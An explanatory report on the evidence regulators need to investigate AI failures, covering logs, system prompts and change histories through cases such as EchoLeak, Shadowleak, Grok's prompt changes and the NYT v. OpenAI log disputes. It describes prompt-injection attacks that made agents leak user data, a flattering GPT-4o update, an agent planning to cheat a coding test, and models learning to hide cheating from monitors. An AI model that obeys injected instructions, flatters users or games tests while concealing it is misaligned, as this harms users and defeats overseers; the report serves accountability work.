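# Which artifacts a regulator needs to investigate an AI model failure

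## What counts as a model failure, and what evidence it leaves

An AI model failure is an event in which a model causes harm or behaves in a way its developer did not intend. A chatbot might give dangerous medical advice. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment account, might send private files to a stranger. A regulator investigating such an event depends mostly on material held by the developer, the company that trained the model (the EU AI Act calls it the provider). That material includes records of what the system did, the instructions it ran under, the data and tests behind it, and the model itself. Each record, file or working system that could serve as evidence is an artifact. Artifacts differ widely in what they can prove, so a regulator has to know what each one is before deciding which to demand.

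The legal triggers for an investigation are narrower than the everyday sense of "failure". Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, also covers some events that have not yet harmed anyone. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act has adopted California's definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares these rules and finds that most policy definitions,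 including the EU's, are based on harm that has already occurred. Deceptive behaviour could therefore be reportable in California but not in the EU.

### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed AI system is a model with a lot of ordinary software around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

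Training produces the model. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a neural network, a very large set of connected simple calculating units. Training software adjusts the strength of each connection so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. These strengths are called weights, and the model consists of the weights and the code that runs them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes pretraining the largest of them on 15.1 trillion tokens. Much of the data for the six models was synthetic, meaning the developer generated it instead of collecting it.

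The next stage is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, or rewards it for outputs that score well, until it follows instructions and handles particular kinds of work. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developer trained a separate version for each of five areas, including search and tool use, merged the five sets of weights into one, and then trained the result again on demonstrations. A bad reward in one area could affect the finished model, and an investigator would need the versions from before the merge to trace the problem to its source. Throughout training, the developer also tests the model's ability and safety, which is called evaluation, and the results influence later training.

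Then the developer or a deployer, an organisation that uses another company's model, builds a product. The builder writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that go before the user's words every time the model runs. The builder also writes scaffolding, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and filters its output. Serving software loads the weights onto specialised chips and passes requests to them, often in a cloud host's data centre. Finally, the user enters a request, and the model may also read web pages, emails or documents on the user's behalf.

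### What each part leaves behind

Commercial developers publish few of these artifacts, so the fully open models are the best guide to their size. K2-Horizon's flagship has 379 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes each, they take 758 gigabytes and fit on one portable drive. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger open model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, the largest open-weight release when it came out in July 2026. At two bytes per parameter, K3 would take 5.6 terabytes, though developers often store weights more compactly.

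A model's training data and checkpoints can take up more storage than the model itself. The pretraining data for the K2-Horizon family comes to 21.6 terabytes. The developer also released 68 checkpoints for the flagship, which are copies of its weights saved during training. If each is as large as the final model, they total about 50 terabytes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents a fully open Swiss model, lists a separate store of checkpoints for each stage after pretraining, so outsiders can trace how the model changed from one stage to the next.

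The text that surrounds a model is tiny by comparison. Copes, in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, counted about 3,200 words in the July 2026 prompt that Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 5. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* describes a fuller version, including tool descriptions, that a user extracted from Claude in 2025. It ran to 16,739 words, or 110 kilobytes. Anthropic publishes dated prompts, as in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), but Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found signs that they omit blocks for particular tools and features. His evidence was the model's own description of its instructions, which could be wrong in detail. Scaffolding is larger. The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which the company accidentally released, contained nearly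 2,000 files and 500,000 lines, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

| Artifact | Where it comes from | Rough size | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pretraining | Tens of terabytes | Developer |
| Fine-tuning records: data, reward signals, settings, checkpoints | Fine-tuning | Gigabytes to tens of terabytes | Developer; the deployer too, if it did its own fine-tuning |
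| Weights | The end of training | Hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes | Developer, with copies at its cloud host; anyone, if the weights are public |
| Evaluation logs: transcripts, scores and notes from tests | Testing before and after release | Varies with the number and length of tests | Developer; outside testers for their own tests |
| System prompt | Product design | Tens of kilobytes, or about a hundred with tool descriptions | Developer or deployer, whichever built the product |
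| Source code, including scaffolding | Engineering of training and product | Up to hundreds of thousands of lines for one product | Developer; the deployer for its own software |
| Interaction logs: inputs, outputs, tool calls, reasoning text | Every use of the system | Kilobytes to a few megabytes per run | Developer, deployer, cloud host or user; sometimes nobody |
| Interpretability tools: methods that read or alter a model's internal activity | Research on the weights | From short programs to large trained models | Developer, or researchers who have the weights |

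There may be no interaction logs for a regulator to obtain. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company retains logs for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and eligible business customers can for now choose to have nothing retained. A failure discovered after six weeks may therefore have left no log anywhere. Anthropic also plans to let customers keep the records on their own infrastructure, in which case a regulator would have to request them from the customer.

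Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence by how fast it disappears. The contents of the chips' memory disappear first, within a request or between requests. The full text given to the model at the moment of failure is usually lost too, unless the serving software saved it. Logs last longer, if they exist. The document collections that the system searches change as people edit them. Weights and training data are the most stable and often the most useful for explaining a cause, but they tend to stay with the developer, out of reach of the people who first notice the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that investigators should collect the short-lived evidence first, even if the weights might eventually prove more. They have not tested the scheme on a body of real cases, but the advice follows from the retention periods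 alone.

### Why a model is unlike ordinary software

Suppose a benefits office finds that its software wrongly rejects applicants over 65. A programmer can find the line of code that compares the applicant's age with 65 and show it to a judge. If the office had used a language model to make the decision, there would be no such line. The code that runs a model mostly multiplies and adds, and it would be the same for a fair model and an unfair one. The rule, if the model followed one, would be in billions of learned numbers that nobody wrote.

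As a result, the developer may not know the cause either. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter users excessively. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that the company could offer only a hypothesis, which was that several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have caused the problem in combination. With ordinary software, a company could usually find the faulty change by reading the code.

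Testing also can't cover every possible input, so passing results show only that the tested inputs caused no failure. A model's answers to the same input also tend to vary, because serving software commonly picks each token partly at random. An investigator can attempt a replay by running the same model version on the recorded inputs to see whether the failure recurs. A single replay without a failure proves little, but many replays give a failure rate, such as three in a hundred runs. That rate applies only to that model version with the same settings, tools and documents.

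Other failures have nothing to do with the weights. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system prompt, which is text that anyone can read. Users of Grok and of the flattering GPT-4o saw much the same thing, a chatbot that had suddenly started behaving oddly. Much of an investigator's work is finding out which part of the system is at fault, and the answer determines which artifacts are worth obtaining.

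### The questions an investigation asks

An investigation has to establish what happened, why it happened, and what the developer knew or should have known. In a hypothetical case described by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a financial advice firm uses another company's model as an assistant. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm's logs, prompts and records of tool calls can establish what happened, but not why.

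The outputs alone leave the cause open. Somebody may have planted bad examples in the fine-tuning data or corrupted a document that the assistant consults. Text that the assistant read may have contained hidden instructions (prompt injection). The developer may have updated the model, or the check on the transaction tool may have been weak. Or the model may have done what its training had made likely, without any attack. In the invented case, the firm shows that the suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The developer, which alone has the training records, traces the behaviour to poisoned examples. The regulator has only the outputs, so it can show a pattern of harm but not its cause. Even the developer's finding needs care, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun regard methods that trace behaviour to training data as indicators, not automatic proof.

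Failures often have more than one cause. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors (training, system prompt, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent encounters) and what they call cognitive errors (visible mistakes such as overlooking an input). A prompt injection typically involves all three, because a web page contains malicious instructions (contextual), the scaffolding fails to filter them (system), and the model follows them (cognitive).

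Investigators can learn what the developer knew from evaluation logs and records of the company's decisions, but not from the model's weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, lists approval emails, escalation threads, board minutes and staff interviews among the sources a company could open to auditors. What the developer should have known is harder to document, because a company that never ran an obvious test has no bad result on file. The investigator then has to ask what tests a careful developer would have run.

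Once a company announces a remedy, an investigator also needs to check whether it works. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot judge the fix from the public notices. To do so, an investigator would need the detailed logs, the model's reasoning text, and a record of what Microsoft changed in its defences. A patch that stops the known email could still let through a reworded version, so the investigator would also want to try variants on the repaired system.

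### Kinds of access

What an investigator can learn depends on the kind of access as well as on the artifact. Black-box access lets an investigator send inputs to a model and see only its outputs, which is roughly what a paying customer can do. White-box access lets an investigator read and change the weights and observe the model's internal activity as it runs. Documentary access covers the material around the model, such as source code, training data, design documents and internal test results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this last kind "outside-the-box" access and separates it from the other two. The distinction is useful because someone with the complete weights but no documents can study what a model does but can't learn what warnings its developer received.

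Definitions of "white-box access" vary. Brundage and colleagues include training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code but typically not training data, while Casper and colleagues place both under documentary access. "Grey-box" is even vaguer, since it can mean either a partial view of the model's internals or logs and prompts without the model. A regulator that orders "white-box access" risks a dispute over what it asked for, and would do better to list the artifacts by name.

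*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. After an incident, that evidence can be unavailable because the developer may have updated or withdrawn the model, and an outsider usually cannot check that the version on offer is the one that failed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact version and settings that produced it. They note that the EU AI Act does not yet define a mechanism for this. Whether a regulator should go beyond black-box access depends partly on how safely a company can grant more.

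### Who investigates

The same failure may concern several authorities. Under the EU AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, developers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product safety. Deployers that discover an incident must inform both the developer and the authorities. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for most other cases. In California, frontier developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

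The kind of harm determines which other authorities are involved. A data protection authority can investigate a leak of personal data, and a consumer authority can investigate a product that misled its buyers, whether or not the event meets any AI law's definition of an incident. If someone sues, liability rules may require a company to disclose evidence to the claimant. What the developer knew may matter more to the court than the exact mechanism inside the model.

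Companies also bring in outside researchers. The investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, is a prominent example of outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to direct government audits, arguing that private auditors can pay higher salaries, bring specialised skills and grow faster. They also acknowledge that the present arrangements are weak because the developer can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and how much of it the public can read.

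## Interaction logs: establishing what happened

The interaction log, which records a deployed system's inputs and outputs, is usually the first artifact a regulator needs and often the first to disappear. An investigator therefore starts by listing every cause that could explain the event and, ideally on the same day, ordering the companies involved to keep the records that could distinguish between those causes. The list determines what the order has to cover, so an investigator who suspects only a prompt injection will ask for the web page or email that the model read, and may let the developer overwrite the record of a software change made the night before.

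### Listing the possible causes

Ezell and colleagues designed their three categories (system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors) for making such a list. They took the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the pilot's mistake to the supervision and company practices behind it.

Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors by the stage at which the agent went wrong: observing, understanding, deciding or acting. In their example, a coding agent has to add card payments to a website. It might overlook a payment route that already exists in the code, or misunderstand what a subscription is and so write nothing to bill customers each month. It might decide to build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available, or forget to handle errors as it writes the code. These labels describe visible behaviour and don't assume a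 human-like mind. Ezell and colleagues place cognitive errors closest to the harm and hold that the system and its context bring those errors about. An investigator who finds that the agent misunderstood subscriptions therefore still has to find out what in the system or its context led to the misunderstanding.

The framework also matches each kind of information to the causes it can help to reveal:

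| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | | |
| User's prompts, and outside text such as web pages | | Yes | |
| Logs from the parts of the scaffolding | Yes | | |
| Reasoning text, responses, actions, timestamps and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documents, change logs and scaffolding code | Yes | | |
| Model version, settings and access to the model (mainly for replay) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
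| Tool details: version, permissions, state, errors | | Yes | |

The matches make a good checklist, but some of the blanks leave out useful evidence. For example, a user's prompt is counted only as evidence about context, but if the same prompt worked last week and fails today, that points to a change in the system. Ezell and colleagues work through only one incident in detail, EchoLeak, using only public information.

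### What the public record of EchoLeak left undecided

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) gives the dates for this flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed its fix in May, and the flaw became public on June 11. Microsoft said that customers did not need to act and that it had no evidence of real attacks. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

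Ezell and colleagues could only partly fill in each part of their framework. On the system side, Copilot's scaffolding had caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, but they could not see how Microsoft had designed it. On the contextual side, an attacker had put a malicious request in an inbox that Copilot could read, but it was unclear which kinds of email would work. The cognitive error could have been that Copilot failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own request, or that it identified the commands as malicious and complied anyway.

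The difference matters for the repair. If the model couldn't distinguish whose instructions it was reading, marking outside text more clearly might help. If it could, and followed them anyway, the problem is more likely to lie in its training. Reddy and Gujral later used Aim's published research to describe which of Microsoft's filters the attack had got past, so the system side is now much clearer. Their account doesn't establish how the model interpreted the email. For that, Ezell and colleagues would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, and the reasoning text.

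Customers would also have struggled to check the statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. A victim would have seen what looked like a broken image. On June 11, a customer that kept 30 days of logs could have looked back only to mid-May, around the time Microsoft fixed the flaw.

### What a usable log contains

In a hypothetical case, a housing association uses an AI agent to answer tenants and pay contractors. An employee tells it to pay the outstanding roofing invoice, and it sends £8,400 to an account that belongs to none of the association's contractors. Somebody may have planted instructions in the invoice, or the agent may have confused two firms with similar names. The supplier database may have contained a wrong account number, or an update the night before may have removed a check on new payees.

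Many systems save only the user's message and the final answer. Here those would be a request to pay the roofer and a confirmation that the agent had done so, which would be consistent with every explanation on the list. A usable log contains the full model input, which is everything the model received, in the order the scaffolding assembled it: system prompt, earlier conversation, request and retrieved documents. The log needs the text of those documents as well as their names, because an investigator who opens the invoice file weeks later may read a version that somebody has since corrected.

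The log needs separate entries for tool calls and their results. The call to the payment system shows the account number that the agent entered. Without it, the investigator can't rule out that the payment software changed the number afterwards. The result of the earlier database lookup shows the number that the agent received. If that entry is missing, the investigator can't tell whether the agent copied a bad record or made the number up. The reasoning text might also show that the agent had found two roofers and picked the one with the more recent invoice, which would suggest a misunderstanding and make fraud less likely.

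Investigators need the remaining fields (model version, sampling settings and timestamps) to test an explanation later. Developers can update a model without changing the product's name, so if the log omits the exact version, investigators may study the wrong model. Sampling settings control how random the choice of each token is. If the association ran its agent with little randomness and the investigator replays it with a lot, the two failure rates aren't comparable. Timestamps let investigators put events from different companies' records in order. If the payment left at 9:04 and somebody edited the supplier's account number at 9:10, the edit did not cause the payment.

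Ezell and colleagues would also keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first. They want records of each tool's state before and after use, and of how the agent obtained its access. Some of this information never reaches the developer, so an order addressed to the developer alone would miss it. For example, an agent's browser snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session, and only the user may know which permissions the agent had.

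### How long logs last

When Ezell and colleagues checked in May 2025, Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. The default is still 30 days for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's outputs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage, according to a motion by the news organisations suing it for copyright infringement (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The plaintiffs quote OpenAI's lawyer telling the court in May 2026 that even material marked for deletion stays for 30 days. Both companies had also signed zero-data-retention contracts with approved customers, agreeing to store nothing by default unless the law required it.

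A regulator who arrives after two months will therefore find very uneven evidence. A conversation in the consumer version of ChatGPT may survive if its user never deleted it, though possibly in compressed storage that is slow to search. A session the developer flagged as a violation may also survive. An ordinary business customer's session has probably gone from the developer's servers. Under a zero-retention contract, it may never have been stored there, and the regulator depends on the deployer or the tool operators having kept a copy. In the invented case, the bank would still have a record of the payment, but it never saw the invoice or the model's reasoning.

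Incident-reporting deadlines don't ensure that logs survive until the regulator hears of an incident. If a developer keeps logs for 30 days, learns of the harm on day 20, and takes the full 15 days that the EU AI Act allows in most cases to report it, the logs expire before the regulator is told. The duty to preserve them has to start when the developer learns of the incident, whether or not an authority has written to it.

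Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation becomes necessary. They also suggest keeping logs longer when an agent makes financial decisions or can use someone's accounts, and restricting who qualifies for zero retention. Longer storage costs money and leaves more private data to steal, so it is easier to justify for risky uses alone than for everyone. They acknowledge that, without regulation, companies would have to adopt these measures voluntarily.

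### Two court fights over records

Much of the evidence in the copyright case *The New York Times v. OpenAI* is the kind an incident investigator would want. The Times sued in December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and in January 2024 it asked OpenAI to preserve the model's outputs. A year later Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes, refused to order wholesale preservation but asked whether OpenAI could instead segregate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. She received no commitment, and on May 13, 2025, her *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where users had requested deletion or privacy laws required it.

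Sixteen months had passed since the Times' letter. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright. If he was right, the surviving logs understate the infringement. The parties later agreed to end the preservation duty as of September 26, 2025, though OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

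The parties next disputed which logs OpenAI had to hand over. The plaintiffs asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, which the National Law Review puts at 0.5% of OpenAI's logs. OpenAI then proposed to search for the plaintiffs' works and produce only the conversations that involved them. Wang rejected the proposal, and Stein affirmed her decision in January 2026. Both held that conversations without any copied articles were still relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. A regulator also needs conversations in which nothing went wrong, because it can't calculate how often a system fails without them.

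OpenAI delivered the 20 million conversations in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and a less redacted version followed in January. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce two further sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and found that its designated witness had not prepared properly. These logs predate OpenAI's filter for blocking the reproduction of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). That makes them valuable, because logs recorded after a repair are little help in establishing how the system behaved before it.

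In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all logs from its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models), compressed tens of billions of consumer chats so that nobody could search them, and kept deleting logs after Wang's order. OpenAI had told the court in 2025 that it had no system for searching a large set of logs for specific content. The plaintiffs say that a company witness later contradicted this under oath, although the public version of the motion blacks out much of his testimony. OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Whether or not these allegations are true, a regulator would be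 wise to ask in writing at the outset what a developer deletes and what search tools it already has.

The outcome of *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a car's driver-assistance system, also depended partly on a missing record. In 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot system engaged ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, hit a parked vehicle and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The car sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes, but Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data. Their forensic expert then recovered it from the car's own computer, and Tesla located its copy. The company denied hiding anything. In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The plaintiffs could recover the data because they had access to the car's computer. Someone harmed by a chatbot usually has no equivalent device to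 examine, since the whole system runs on the company's servers.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles, and most people whose chats end up in a large sample have no connection to the dispute. OpenAI (2025) told the district court that disclosure on this scale violated the rule that demands for evidence must be proportionate. Wang accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere but ordered OpenAI to hand over the chats anyway. Privacy is a strong objection to a demand for millions of strangers' conversations, but a much weaker one when a regulator asks for the sessions in which a known failure occurred, especially if the affected users have complained and agree to the disclosure.

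Redaction is the usual compromise, but it takes time. In a November 2025 letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said that removing identifying details from 20 million records was technically complicated and would take until the end of the month. Redaction can also remove the evidence. If a model revealed someone's home address, a tool that blanks out addresses will hide the failure. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the initial incident report and giving investigators fuller ones if the case merits it. The investigator could then ask for particular passages to be restored, without receiving everything.

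Sampling exposes fewer people's conversations, but a small sample can miss rare failures. If a model fails in one conversation out of 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one failure. A sample of 20 million would contain around 200. The sample also has to be random. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the conversations originally selected because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that the replacements left too few of the conversations they most wanted, those in which ChatGPT had looked up news online. Any regulator who accepts a sample should ask for a list of substitutions and the reason for each.

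Investigators can read the records on the company's premises, so the company doesn't have to hand over a copy. OpenAI arranged this for its training data in the New York Times' lawsuit, using laptops in a room in San Francisco. The plaintiffs counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later said that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the plaintiffs had requested a settings change that wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that they could simply repeat their searches. Investigators would avoid that dispute if they saved their queries and results where the company cannot alter them.

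### How logs mislead

A log can look complete when it isn't. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Shadowleak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. A malicious email could make the agent send private data from the user's Gmail inbox to an attacker. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, it might not appear in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on an employer's computers. An investigator with only the employer's records could conclude that nothing had leaked. In the investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, some transcripts were incomplete and others were altered.

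The best way to test whether a log is complete is to compare it with records kept by people with different interests. Payments in the agent's log should match the bank's records one for one. Many developers charge by the token, so their billing systems hold a separate count of how much text the model processed. If the bill covers far more text than the log contains, the log is missing something, possibly hidden reasoning or repeated attempts. Gaps in the numbering of log entries are also worth asking about.

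To check a log's integrity, the investigator should compute its hash on receipt. A hash is a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file, so a matching hash later shows that the file is the one the company delivered. Hashes can reveal edits made before delivery only if the logging software computed them as it recorded entries and stored them where the company could not change them. The investigator should also ask for the original file rather than an export, because exporting can drop fields or merge entries.

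Reasoning text is the part of a log most likely to persuade a reader, and it needs the most caution. It can be very revealing. Ezell and colleagues recount that an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat on a coding test by skipping the checks on its work. But they warn that the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. They cite 2023 experiments in which Miles Turpin and others arranged the example questions so that the correct option was always "A". The models leaned towards "A" on new questions and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern.

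Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that models penalised for writing about cheating can learn to hide it. Innocent-looking reasoning therefore does not rule out deception, though a stated plan to deceive someone is a serious lead. An investigator should ask whether the developer trained the model on the content of its reasoning, and whether the log holds the original text or a summary.

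Even a complete and accurate log shows only the order of events. Suppose the housing association's log shows that the agent opened an invoice with hidden instructions at 9:03 and sent the money at 9:04. The instructions look like the cause, but the agent might have paid the same account without them because the supplier database was already wrong. To find out, someone has to run the same model many times both with and without the hidden instructions and compare how often the money goes to the wrong account.

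## System prompts and the history of configuration changes

The system prompt is the easiest artifact to obtain, and it often answers an investigator's question without other evidence. It is a text file that a developer can send within a day and a non-specialist can read in an hour, and it seldom contains anyone's private conversations. It is also one of the easiest parts of a system to change, because an employee with the right permissions can edit it in minutes, while producing new weights requires a training run. Two computer scientists told 404 Media in May 2025 that someone who wanted to change a chatbot's output fast, with little regard for side effects, would edit the prompt. If a chatbot starts behaving oddly overnight, the first thing to request is a dated list of changes to its prompt and settings.

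Old versions of a prompt can also show what the developer knew. In September 2024 Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stop it from calling news from after its training "unverified" or "rumors". Ezell and colleagues think the company may have done so because the model's answers were confusing people. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Drew Breunig found many such "hotfixes" in a later Claude prompt. A dated hotfix suggests that the developer knew of a problem by that date. But some additions only supply facts. A 2026 prompt that Willison quotes states that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models that June, which Claude could not have learned in training.

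### Grok in May 2025

Grok answers people who tag it on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began making unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, including in answers to questions about a baseball player's salary and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC reproduced the behaviour. The remarks stopped within hours, and Platformer noted that many of the replies were then deleted.

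xAI published its explanation late the next day, and VentureBeat reproduces it. At about 3:15 AM PST on May 14, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did it had got around the company's code review for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

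The statement didn't say what the change was, who made it or how it got past review. It also gave no time for the repair, so "several hours" is the best public estimate of how long the change was live. The start time is ambiguous too, because California is on daylight time in May and 3:15 AM PST, taken literally, was 4:15 AM on local clocks. An investigator matching a prompt change to logged answers should ask for times in UTC.

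The prompt's change history could settle all this, but xAI has only described it, not released it. Without it, people asked Grok for an explanation. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci obtained what Grok presented as its "verbatim" instructions, which Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* quotes. They directed it to treat the genocide narrative as real, even if the query was unrelated, which fits the behaviour closely. But Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) reports a different explanation from Grok, that a fine-tuning update had given the topic too much weight. Grok's answers were at best leads, because chatbots can invent plausible accounts of their own instructions and Grok was by then citing posts and news articles about the scandal as evidence.

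A similar incident had occurred in February, when a prompt change briefly stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin wrote that the person had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", in a post that Willison preserved. So three months before the May failure, xAI knew that one employee could alter the live prompt alone. That knowledge may matter more than the wording of the change to a regulator asking what the company should have prevented.

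### Grok in July 2025

On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks for hours. PolitiFact reported that over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had added instructions to Grok's public prompt on GitHub to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Willison's best guess was that these lines caused the problem. xAI removed a public instruction on the day of the posts, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

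xAI later blamed something else. Its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, traced the failure to a software update at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7. The update was to an "upstream code path", and it brought a set of retired instructions back into use. It was live for 16 hours, which puts the end at about 3 PM on July 8. xAI had noticed bad responses that morning, so at least three hours passed before it switched the bot off.

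xAI ran ablations to find the lines responsible, removing parts of the instructions and seeing how the answers changed. It identified three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another asked it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third asked it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to echo earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

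In an August letter to members of Congress, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". According to Jewish Insider, which obtained the letter, she wrote that it involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, and that other services using the same model were unaffected. Her account would be easy to check by giving the model the same posts with and without the retired instructions. xAI has not published failure rates from its own tests, so outsiders have had to trust the result.

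None of the lines that xAI blamed had ever appeared in its published prompts. Willison pointed out that the company updated the GitHub collection by hand, and urged it to publish new prompts automatically as they went live. Publishing the prompts, the remedy xAI had promised in May, therefore did not reveal the instructions that mattered in July and drew attention to the wrong ones. The useful records were the instructions as the model received them and the history of the software update that reintroduced them.

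In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, lawmakers Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025) asked what tests xAI had run before its updates of May 14 and July 4. By xAI's account, the update that caused the failure came on July 7. The company could have answered the question about July 4 truthfully and in full without mentioning the July 7 update. A regulator that requests every change made in the month before the failure, whatever its type, doesn't have to guess the right date.

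### Claude Code in spring 2026

A change history is even more useful when several things go wrong at once. In March 2026 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Live in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
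| Software bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt line limiting the length of answers | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

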